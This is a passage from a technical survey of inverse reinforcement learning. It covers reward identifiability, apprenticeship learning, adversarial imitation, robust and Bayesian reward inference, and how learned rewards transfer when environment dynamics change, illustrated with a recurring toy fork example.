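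We can see why no other change works by looking at occupancy measures. A policy's return is a linear function of its occupancy measure. Any mixture of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. Two linear functions that order all the points of such a set in the same way can differ only by a positive factor c and a constant, which means that the reward R₂ − cR₁ gives every policy the same return. Under that reward, no action in any reachable state can be better than another. Every Q-value in a state s therefore equals the state's value V(s), and the Bellman equation gives

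E[R₂(s, a, s') − cR₁(s, a, s')] = V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

The right side is potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the next state. The two rewards thus differ by the factor c, by shaping, and by redistribution, which leaves the average over next states unchanged.

Of these three changes, only scaling affects the optimal advantages, and it multiplies them all by the same number. We can therefore compare two rewards by comparing their advantages. In the fork with three branches, the true advantages are 0, −0.4 and −0.9, and the learned ones are 0, −0.9 and −0.4. Multiplying the true advantages by a single number cannot produce the learned ones, so the rankings must differ somewhere.

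A softmax expert's policy determines the ranking. With β = 1, the expert in this fork takes actions 1, 2 and 3 about 48%, 32% and 20% of the time, while under the learned reward it would take them about 48%, 20% and 32%. The observer does not need to know β, because the ranking does not depend on the reward's scale. An optimal expert takes action 1 every time under both rewards, so its choices do not distinguish them. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except those with just one state and two actions, allows rewards with the same optimal policies and different rankings.

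### Agreement in every environment

Two rewards that rank all policies the same way in one environment can rank them differently in another. In the original fork, the true reward gives the same ranking as a substitute reward that gives 0.9 for taking action 1, wherever it leads. In the swapped fork, a program that optimises the substitute still takes action 1, which now leads to B, and has a regret of 0.9.

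This is consistent with potential shaping being harmless under any dynamics, which *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) relies on when it treats shaped rewards as equivalent even after transfer. In the original fork, the two rewards look like shaped versions of each other, with Φ(A) = 1. But shaping adds the 0.9 for arriving in A, whichever action leads there. Once the observer writes the reward on states and actions alone, the 0.9 is attached to action 1 and stays with it when the dynamics change.

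In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) worked out what full agreement requires for rewards that depend only on the state. They split a person's reward into a permanent part θ, which the program does not know, and a task reward R, which it knows. For a driver, θ might reward courtesy to pedestrians and other vehicles, and R might reward completing a parallel park. The person acts optimally for the sum θ + R. Two candidates θ and θ' are behaviourally equivalent if θ + R and θ' + R have the same optimal policies for every task reward R and every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

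Amin and colleagues prove that θ and θ' are equivalent if and only if they differ by a constant. One direction holds because adding a constant changes every policy's return by the same amount. The other direction uses the task reward R = −θ'. Then θ' + R is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal under it. If θ − θ' is not constant, then θ + R, which equals θ − θ', is lower in some state i than in some state j. In an environment where the agent in i can either stay there or move to j for good, staying is a mistake under θ + R but not under θ' + R, so the two candidates have different optimal policies.

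Amin and Singh's earlier result, described in the previous section, also left the scale of the reward undetermined. Task rewards determine the scale because their size is known and fixed. In the original fork, doubling the true reward changes nothing if the program optimises that reward alone. The scale matters once there is a task reward of 1.5 for leaving B. Under the true reward, A gives 1 and B gives 1.5, so action 2 is best. Under the doubled reward, A gives 2 and B still gives 1.5, so the program takes action 1 and loses 0.45. A person's choices between permanent concerns and task rewards of known size therefore show how large those concerns are.

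Two rewards on whole steps can rank policies alike under all dynamics even if they differ by more than shaping and scaling. Skalse and Abate give an example in which the only rewarded action is a₁ in state s₁. One reward function gives 1 if a₁ leads back to s₁ and 0.5 if it leads to s₂, and the other swaps these amounts. Under any dynamics, a₁ has a positive average reward in s₁, and a policy's return is that average times the discounted number of times it takes a₁ there. Both reward functions therefore rank policies by that discounted number, although shaping and scaling generally can't turn one function into the other. This is consistent with the converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved for shaping, which concerns changes that have to be safe whatever the original reward is.

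### When the future use is unknown

The sufficiency test assumes that a reward matters only through what people compute from it. Amin and colleagues defend a version of this view when they call the remaining differences between equivalent rewards "merely representational and of no real consequence". The main objection is that nobody may know what the reward will be used for when it is learned, and the test needs a definite g. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* supports this objection. It argues that a chess program trained to imitate people can become at most slightly better than they are, and that inventing wholly new strategies takes something like reward maximisation. It therefore predicts that people will eventually tell an AI system to optimise a reward in a large, open-ended domain, where they could hardly list the situations in advance.

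One reply is to let g cover every use that might arise, as Amin and colleagues do with their tasks. If the same task recurs forever, the program never identifies the reward, but after one demonstration it can copy the person and act optimally from then on. At the other extreme, the program may face any task. For a simplified version of the problem, where each policy is a single option with known features, they prove that a program that can no longer lose more than ε in any possible task must know every component of the reward to within ε. So the part of the reward that matters grows with the range of possible uses, until it includes everything except the constant.

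The objection is therefore consistent with the claim that only behaviour matters, but it shows that behaviour in the original environment is not enough to judge a reward that may be used elsewhere. An observer who cannot limit where the reward will be used has to aim for matching behaviour in every environment, which demonstrations from a single environment generally cannot ensure.

The objection is stronger when the user wants to understand the expert rather than act well. Skalse and Abate mainly have this purpose in mind, and say that the inferred preferences should then match the expert's true intentions as faithfully as possible. To tell whether the expert wanted to leave A or to take action 1, the user needs data from outside the original fork, such as the expert's choice in the swapped fork. If two rewards differ only by genuine shaping, no change of dynamics would help tell them apart.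 *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* uses this freedom to search the shaped versions of a learned reward for one that is easier to read, so the timing of rewards in the result is not evidence of what the expert wanted.

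## Acting well without knowing which reward is true

A program can act well without identifying the true reward if its policy does well under every reward that might be true. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm achieves this by comparing the program's policy with the expert's, so it doesn't need to identify the true reward.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the observer knows k features of each state, written φ(s), each with a value between 0 and 1. In a driving task, one feature might indicate whether the car has just hit another car, and a second feature might indicate whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The observer does not know the weights w, only that their absolute values add up to at most 1.

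The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's return is w · μ(π). Suppose a policy π has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then for every permitted w,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 · ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the Euclidean length of w is never larger than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The program therefore achieves a return within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are, without having to identify them.

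The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward w · φ.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, since it computes a candidate reward that would explain why the expert did not choose any of the other policies. The max-margin version solves the same problem as a support vector machine, a standard classifier, separating one point from a set of others. A simpler projection version keeps a single point μ̄, a mixture of the feature expectations found so far, and uses w = μ_E − μ̄. After each new policy, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the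 line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations. The margin t is then the distance from μ̄ to μ_E.

In the fork, suppose the two features indicate whether the decision maker is in A or in B. An expert that always takes action 1 has feature expectations (0.9, 0). If the projection version starts from the policy that always takes action 2, which has feature expectations (0, 0.9), its first weights are (0.9, −0.9). The best policy for these weights takes action 1 and matches the expert's feature expectations, so the algorithm stops. The weights give B a reward of −0.9 when its true reward is 0, but the policy has no regret.

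When the algorithm stops, for any permitted weights w, at least one of the policies it has found falls short of the expert by no more than ε, but which one may depend on w. Abbeel and Ng suggest having a person inspect the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the program can mix them by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. The mixture closest to the expert lies within ε of μ_E, so the short proof above covers it for all permitted weights.

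Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations. In the projection version, the new policy maximises return in the direction from μ̄ to μ_E, so it goes at least as far in that direction as the expert does. The line from μ̄ to the new policy therefore passes closer to μ_E than μ̄ was, and the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each iteration until it falls below ε.

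The observer also has to estimate μ_E from recorded trajectories. For the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k / δ)

trajectories. Neither bound contains the number of states. The bounds are also very cautious. With 64 features, a tolerated loss of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the second asks for about 100,000 trajectories.

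### The experiments of 2004

Abbeel and Ng's own experiments needed far fewer. They tested the algorithm on the grid of 128 by 128 cells described in the first section, with one feature for each of the 64 blocks. Each action had a 30% chance of producing a random move instead. The two versions converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly ahead. A few expert trajectories were enough for the algorithm to come close to the expert's return. A program that copied the expert's action in each recorded state, and acted randomly in all others, needed many more trajectories. Two other programs learned one rule for choosing actions in each block and never reached the expert's level, because the best action varies within a block. The algorithm needed even fewer trajectories when it knew in advance which blocks carried a reward.

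In Abbeel and Ng's second experiment, one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, from avoiding collisions to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm used 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After it had run for 30 iterations, Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection. They report that the learned policy reproduced the style in every case. The evidence is qualitative because there was no true reward to score the policies against.

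The learned weights mostly made sense, with a negative weight on collisions for the careful style and a positive one for the aggressive style. But they also included preferences that the driver had not shown. In one style the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored all other cars, yet the algorithm gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51.

### Doing better than the expert

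A program that matches the expert's features also reproduces the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee keeps the program's return from being much higher than the expert's, as well as from being much lower. They remove the upper limit by assuming that the observer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. The observer can then reverse the bad features and take all weights to be nonnegative and to add up to 1.

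They then treat learning as a game between two players. One chooses a policy ψ, possibly a mixture, and the other chooses the weights that make this policy look worst in comparison with the expert:

v⋆ = max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

The value v⋆ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v⋆ would be the same if the weights were chosen first. The policy player could then choose an optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. If some policy is better than the expert on every feature, v⋆ is positive and the program is sure to beat the expert.

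Suppose the expert in the fork tosses a coin, and the observer knows that A is not bad and B is not good. With features +1 for A and −1 for B, the expert has feature expectations (0.45, −0.45), while always taking action 1 gives (0.9, 0). Always taking action 1 is better by 0.45 on both features, so v⋆ = 0.45. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would reproduce the coin toss. If the observer knew only that neither A nor B is bad, v⋆ would be 0 because more time in A means less time in B, and the program would also toss a coin.

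Syed and Schapire solve the game by repeatedly adjusting the weights. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and computes an optimal policy for them. It then lowers the relative weight of features on which this policy does well compared with the expert, and repeats the process with the new weights. After T rounds it returns an even mixture of all the policies. This mixture's return is at least the expert's return plus v⋆ − ε, and the number of rounds needed grows with ln k rather than k ln k.

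They compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm, fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game, fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm, bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
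| Game, bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

The last row comes from a version that sets μ_E to zero and so maximises the worst-case return without any demonstrations. Its results match those of the program given the bad expert's demonstrations, which suggests that the improvement there came from the assumed signs rather than the demonstrations. The signs also determine what counts as an improvement. In Abbeel and Ng's experiment, the aggressive driver was asked to hit cars, which Syed and Schapire's algorithm would have treated as a mistake. Syed and Schapire advise including both a feature and its negative when the sign is uncertain. If the observer does this for every feature, v⋆ becomes 0 and the program imitates the expert.

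### Matching occupancy measures

Few people can list all the features that matter to a driver. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) let the reward be any function of state and action, which amounts to having one feature for every state-action pair. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure, up to the factor 1 − γ, so a policy that matches them earns the expert's return under every such reward.

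Ho and Ermon prove that inverse reinforcement learning already does this implicitly. They write the problem in terms of costs, which are negative rewards, and use the maximum causal entropy model. Consider the problem of finding the occupancy measure ρ with the highest entropy H(ρ), subject to ρ(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) for every state and action. A standard way to solve a constrained problem is to attach a price c(s, a) to each constraint and work with

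−H(ρ) + Σ c(s, a) [ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)]

Minimising the Lagrangian over the occupancy measure ρ with the multipliers c fixed is ordinary reinforcement learning with cost function c and an entropy bonus. Maximising the result over c is inverse reinforcement learning. The learned cost function is thus a set of multipliers that makes the constraints hold, and a policy trained on it has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Potential shaping of c cancels in the Lagrangian, so the policy matches the expert whichever shaped version the algorithm finds.

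Exact matching is impractical with limited data. In a large environment, the recorded trajectories miss most state-action pairs, and a policy that matched them exactly could never visit those pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty on the cost function, which replaces exact matching with minimizing a distance between the two occupancy measures. Different penalties give different imitation algorithms. A penalty that allows only costs that are weighted sums of a few features gives a version of Abbeel and Ng's method with an entropy bonus.

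Ho and Ermon's new algorithm trains two models together. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes them as a discriminator that learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and a policy that learns to reproduce the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the objective as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures, minus a weighted entropy bonus. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Ho and Ermon report that the algorithm beat competing methods by a wide margin on complex simulated control tasks.

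### Averaging over the feasible rewards

Matching works when the program only needs to perform as well as the expert in the expert's environment. For other uses, the program needs a rule for choosing a policy when the feasible set contains many rewards. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say that most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from the set and act as if it were true. They object that this choice has no clear justification and that the algorithms don't estimate the loss it might cause.

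Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, averages over the rewards instead. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward and uses the expert model to calculate how likely the demonstrations are under it. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of each reward after seeing the demonstrations. A program can then choose the policy with the smallest expected loss. This is easy to compute when the dynamics are known, because a policy's return J is linear in the reward:

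E[ J(π, R) ] = J(π, E[R])

Any policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the highest expected return. The user can plan with this single reward even if it is not the true one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives explicit formulas for a similar average, the centroid of the feasible set, under each of the three expert models. It also proves that a program can use this centroid for imitation.

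Planning with the mean is justified if the user cares about average loss and the prior describes the uncertainty well. The second condition is hard to meet, because demonstrations cannot correct the prior within the feasible set. If the observer of the fork initially assigns 40% probability to the reward of 1 for leaving A and 60% to the substitute reward of 0.9 for taking action 1, a million demonstrations will not change these probabilities. In the swapped fork, the two rewards favour different actions by the same margin of 0.9, so the program takes action 1 only because of the prior.

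The posterior also gives a probabilistic bound on any policy's regret. The observer draws many rewards from the posterior, computes the policy's regret under each and takes, say, the 95th percentile. If the prior and the expert model are right, the true regret has at most a 5% chance of exceeding this figure. For the policy that always takes action 1 in the swapped fork, the expected regret is 0.36, but the 95th percentile is 0.9, because there is a 40% chance that the reward for leaving A is the true one.

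A cautious user may prefer a policy with a higher average loss but a smaller risk of a large loss. Brown, Niekum and Petrik's *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), as Lazzati and Metelli describe it, generalises the Bayesian approach with risk measures. One common risk measure is the average loss over the worst part of the posterior. In the example, always taking action 1 is still best if the user averages over the worst 90%. If the user averages over the worst half, the best policy takes each action half the time, which loses 0.45 under either reward.

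### Minimising the worst-case loss

Lazzati and Metelli do without a prior. Let 𝓡 be the feasible set and L(R, x) the loss from choosing x when R is the true reward. For a program that has to act, x is a policy and L is its regret. Their rule chooses the x with the smallest worst-case loss, and they call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the intended use:

I = min over x of max over R in 𝓡 of L(R, x)

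The uninformativeness is a graded version of the sufficiency test of Skalse and colleagues. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli with one state and three actions, the feasible set contains only the rewards (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0). The rewards disagree about the best action, so the data fail the original test. But always taking the first action loses at most Δ, which may be small enough to accept. Lazzati and Metelli's rule reduces the maximum loss to Δ / (1 + Δ) by taking the first action with probability 1 / (1 + Δ) and the second otherwise. They also suggest that an equal mixture of the first two actions would be better than always taking the first, but this is a mistake when Δ is small, because the equal mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward.

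We can apply the rule to the fork with an optimal expert that always takes action 1. Let all four unknown rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without some limit on the scale, the worst-case loss could be infinite. Write d = R(S, 1) − R(S, 2) and e = R(A) − R(B), which both lie between −1 and 1. The expert's choice shows that

d + 0.9e ≥ 0

In the original fork, always taking action 1 is optimal for every reward that satisfies this inequality, so the worst-case loss is 0 even though the observer knows little about the reward.

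In the swapped fork, action 1 leads to B, so its advantage over action 2 is d − 0.9e. This is largest when d = 1 and e = −1, which the inequality allows because 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Action 1 is then better by 1.9. The opposite extreme is e = 1 and d = −0.9, where the inequality only just holds and action 2 is better by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. A program that takes action 1 with probability p loses up to 1.9(1 − p) in the first case and 1.8p in the second. The first amount falls as p rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

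1.9(1 − p) = 1.8p, so p = 1.9 / 3.7 ≈ 0.51

The worst-case loss is 1.8 × 0.51 ≈ 0.92. The table compares this policy with the two pure choices. The true reward in the last column is 1 for leaving A.

| Policy in the swapped fork | Worst-case loss | Regret under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Always action 2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

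Without demonstrations, action 2 could also be better by 1.9, and taking each action with probability 0.5 would lose at most 0.95. Watching an optimal expert in the original fork therefore reduces the worst-case loss in the swapped fork by only about 0.03. A softmax expert with a known β of 1 would be more useful, because its choices show that d + 0.9e = 0.9. The advantage of action 1 in the swapped fork then lies between −0.9 and 1.1, and the best mixture takes action 1 with probability 0.55 and loses at most about 0.50.

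A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the four rewards would choose the first row of the table. Under the posterior mean, action 1 is better in the swapped fork, but only by about 0.05. The minimax rule gives up this small average gain to halve the worst-case loss. Whether that is sensible depends on how plausible the extreme rewards are, and the rule does not weight rewards by plausibility.

### Rob-ReL

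Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, is for one use, estimating how much better one given policy is than another under the expert's reward. It accepts demonstrations from experts who are optimal to within a stated tolerance, as well as comparisons of trajectories or of whole policies. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often each policy visits each state-action pair, and it explores the demonstrators' environments to estimate their dynamics. It then searches the feasible set for the smallest and largest possible differences in return, m and M, alternating between adjusting the reward and adjusting the penalties for violating the constraints. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, (M + m) / 2, as its estimate, and the uninformativeness is (M − m) / 2.

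Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint by some margin. No such reward exists if the user models an expert as exactly optimal, because no expert can do better than the best policy under any reward. The user therefore has to allow such an expert at least a little suboptimality.

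The experiment simulates a person, Alice, on a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles. Her true rewards for visiting them are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate by how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the correct answer is 0.39. Rob-ReL received one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. It found that the difference could lie anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02 and returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of 1.64. The actual error was 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the data did not establish which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli call the experiment illustrative. They gave Rob-ReL the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment did not test how well it learns from limited data.

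An estimate of this kind can be poor even in the original fork, where the worst-case loss from acting is 0. After watching an optimal expert, the user knows only that action 1 is better than action 2 by between 0 and 1.9. The best estimate, 0.95, could be off by as much as 0.95.

### A policy instead of a reward

Most of these methods arguably avoid the inverse problem, since they produce a policy and leave the reward unknown, and their developers largely agree. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the reward and that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes their "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* says that Ho and Ermon's method cannot be fully classified as inverse reinforcement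 learning, for the same reason. Once the policy matches the expert, no discriminator can do better than guessing, so an ideal one gives the same output everywhere and contains no information about what the expert wants. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether rewards from imitation methods are good enough to train a new policy.

Ho and Ermon reply that the learner's goal is often to act like the expert, so there may be no reason to spend effort learning a reward that does not directly specify how to act. The objection has little force for that goal, because the guarantee covers exactly what the user wants. The objection matters more when the user wants to explain the expert's behaviour or to act in a different environment.

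The guarantee also depends on the features. Suppose the observer of the fork uses a single feature that is 1 in both A and B. Every policy has the same feature expectation, 0.9, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm immediately returns the policy it started with. That policy may have a regret of 0.9. If the features can approximate the true reward closely, the additional loss is small, at most proportional to the largest error in any state. Matching the whole occupancy measure removes the need to choose features, but requires enough data to estimate how often the expert visits each state-action pair.

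Finally, the environment has to stay the same. In the original fork, the expert's occupancy measure includes both taking action 1 in S and visiting A, and no policy in the swapped fork can do both. An observer who knew that only A and B matter could still match the expert's features in the swapped fork by taking action 2. But even a perfect match earns only what the expert earned, so if the new environment had a third branch with a reward of 5, matching features would not lead the observer to take it.

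## Using a learned reward in a changed environment

A program that optimises a reward of 0.9 for taking action 1 acts correctly in the fork but goes to B in the swapped fork. It fails there even with a correct model of the new dynamics and perfect planning, because the old dynamics are built into the reward it learned.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how this happens. Suppose that in training, action a in state s always led to the state T(s, a). A shaped reward written on states and actions is then

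R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

With Φ(A) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the formula moves the reward from leaving A to taking action 1 in S. Because T describes the training dynamics, R' still rewards action 1 after the dynamics change.

### What the reward may depend on

Whether a learned reward still works after the swap depends partly on its inputs. In the table, the expert is a softmax expert with β = 1, whose choices in the original fork imply a value gap of 0.9.

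| Inputs of the reward | What the demonstrations determine | Value of action 1 minus value of action 2 in the swapped fork |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | R(S, 1) + 0.9 R(A) − R(S, 2) − 0.9 R(B) = 0.9 | any number |
| State, action and next state | R(S, 1, A) + 0.9 R(A) − R(S, 2, B) − 0.9 R(B) = 0.9 | any number |
| State only | R(A) − R(B) = 1 | −0.9 |

Demonstrations leave the most undetermined when the reward depends on whole transitions. Suppose the observer learned from another source that R(A) = 1 and R(B) = 0. With a reward on states and actions, the observer could then infer that both actions in S have the same reward, and the program would choose correctly after the swap. With a reward on transitions, this knowledge would not help, because action 1 in the swapped fork takes the program from S to B and action 2 from S to A, and neither transition was possible in training. The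 demonstrations contain no information about R(S, 1, B) or R(S, 2, A), so the program's choice depends on whatever values the learning algorithm happens to give them.

A reward that depends only on states can explain the expert's choice only by giving A a higher reward than B. After the swap, the program therefore takes action 2 to reach A and earns the full 0.9. This result assumes that the expert's own reward depends only on states, which the demonstrations cannot test. If the expert instead liked taking action 1 for its own sake, a state-only reward would explain its behaviour just as well, but the program would still take action 2 and lose 0.9.

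### When the probabilities change

A transition does not have to be new to cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues prove that any change in an action's probabilities can be enough. Let τ₁ be the dynamics in training and τ₂ the dynamics in use, and let R₁ be the true reward. Choose any function L(s, a) at all. Their Theorem 4.2 guarantees that some reward R₂ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s')] = E[R₁(s, a, s')] under τ₁, for all s and a

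E[R₂(s, a, s')] = L(s, a) under τ₂, for all s and a where τ₁ and τ₂ differ

The first equation means that R₂ differs from the true reward only by successor-state redistribution in the training environment, so no expert behaviour there can distinguish the two. The second means that R₂ can have any average in the new environment. The proof takes each state-action pair separately and treats the old and new probabilities of the next states as two vectors. Two different probability vectors are never multiples of each other, so some set of rewards always satisfies both equations.

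For example, suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability in training, and the true reward is 0 in both cases. A learned reward of 50 for X and −50 for Y also averages 0. If the probability of X rises to 51%, the learned average becomes 25.5 − 24.5 = 1, while the true average is still 0. Such a small change in probability causes an error this large only because the learned rewards are large. If they had to lie between −1 and 1, the average could be off by at most 0.02. Limiting the size of rewards therefore makes guarantees possible for small changes in dynamics.

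The theorem depends on rewards that take the next state as an input. If the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and action, nothing can be redistributed across next states. Skalse and colleagues caution that restricting the reward this way assumes that the true reward has that form, which may be false. Restricting the reward to states and actions also does not solve the problem of the substitute reward in the fork. In a deterministic environment, the action determines the next state, so a reward on states and actions can imitate every kind of potential shaping.

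### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward R' disentangled with respect to a true reward R and a set of dynamics if R' and R have the same optimal policy under all dynamics in the set. They use the maximum causal entropy model, in which every reward has exactly one optimal policy. The reward for taking action 1 is disentangled with respect to the original fork alone, but not with respect to a set that also contains the swapped fork.

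Fu and colleagues argue in their Theorem 5.2 that if the true reward depends only on the state, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the state. For rewards on states and actions, this follows from considering dynamics under which all actions in a state lead to the same place. An expert with a state-only reward is then indifferent between the actions, and R' produces the same indifference only if it gives the same reward for every action. Fu and colleagues instead use an example much like the fork, in which the agent returns to S after each visit to A or B, gaining 1 when it leaves A and losing 1 when it leaves B. Moving these amounts to the actions in S makes no difference until the actions swap their effects. The agent then visits B forever, and its losses grow without limit.

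As stated, Theorem 5.2 also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is too strong for those rewards. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a state-only reward makes the reward depend on the next state but leaves the optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics. The example with S, A and B does not rule out this case, because it attaches the reward to an action.

Suppose the true reward R and the learned reward R' both depend only on the state and produce the same policy in training. In the opposite direction, Fu and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that R' is then disentangled for all dynamics, provided that the training dynamics are decomposable. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. This holds, for example, if the agent can get from any state to any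 other and always has an action that lets it stay where it is.

The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same softmax policy differ by shaping, averaged over the next state. For some function f on states,

R'(s) − R(s) = γ E[f(s')] − f(s) for every action a

The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of f after s must be the same whichever action the agent takes. In a deterministic environment, f must therefore have the same value in every state that can follow s. If all states are linked, f is the same everywhere, and R' and R differ only by a constant.

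The fork is not decomposable. A and B are linked because S leads to both, but no state leads to both A and the end, so the demonstrations determine R(A) − R(B) but not R(A) itself. The difference is enough for the swapped fork, but not for an environment where action 2 ends the process at once and action 1 still leads to A. The state-only reward with R(A) = −1 and R(B) = −2 fits the demonstrations, but in this environment it makes action 1 worth −0.9 and action 2 worth 0. The program therefore ends the process immediately, which loses 0.9 under the true reward.

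### Separating the reward from the shaping term

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, is the algorithm that Fu and colleagues built on this theory. Like Ho and Ermon's imitation method, it trains a discriminator and a learner against each other, but its discriminator has a special form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π is the learner's current policy, which is known, and f is the learned function. The learner receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), so it maximises f plus an entropy bonus.

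When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 at every step. Unlike in Ho and Ermon's method, this discriminator is still informative, because D = 1/2 means that exp(f) equals the expert's probability of taking the action. An unrestricted f is therefore the logarithm of the expert's policy, which equals the soft advantage of each action. A program that optimises this f in the swapped fork still takes action 1.

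The algorithm cannot simply restrict f to states, because f has to account for the expert's preferences between actions. Fu and colleagues therefore write f as the sum of a reward g and a shaping term made from a second learned function h:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γ h(s') − h(s)

If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage has the same form, R(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the expert's soft value function. Setting the two expressions equal for every possible transition, and using the links between states as before, gives

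g(s) = R(s) + constant, h(s) = V(s) + constant

The shaping term thus contains everything that depends on the training dynamics. To transfer the reward, the user discards h and trains a new policy on g.

Fu and colleagues checked this in small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and that reward led to an optimal policy under new dynamics. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random in the new environment. They also tested transfer with simulated mazes and a four-legged robot.

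Restricting the reward to states can lower performance even without transfer. When Fu and colleagues used AIRL purely for imitation, the restriction reduced a simulated swimmer's score only slightly, from 139.1 to 136.4, but reduced a simulated running robot's score from 1839.8 to 891.9.

### Random outcomes and the rank condition

Theorem 5.1 does not require deterministic dynamics, but when outcomes are random, it should require more than links between states. In an environment where every action leads to a uniformly random state, all states are linked, so the dynamics are decomposable. But the expert's choices have no effect, so it chooses each action equally often whatever its state-only reward is, and an observer learns nothing about that reward. The gap in the proof is the step from expectations to individual states. When outcomes are random, the expected value of f must be the same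 for every action, but f can still differ between the possible next states.

We can repair the condition by comparing actions directly. For each state and each pair of actions, take the difference between their probabilities of reaching every next state:

Σ_s' [τ(s' | s, a) − τ(s' | s, a')] f(s') = 0

The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when only constant functions f satisfy all these equations, which means that the difference vectors span |𝒮| − 1 dimensions. In a deterministic environment, this condition is equivalent to decomposability. Some kinds of randomness don't affect identifiability. For example, if each action works as intended 70% of the time and otherwise produces a random move whose distribution doesn't depend on the action, the difference vectors shrink to 0.7 times their length but span the same space.

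Two papers from 2024 propose another replacement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the matrix P of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, averaged over its actions. Their condition, with I for the identity matrix, is

rank(P − I) = |𝒮| − 1

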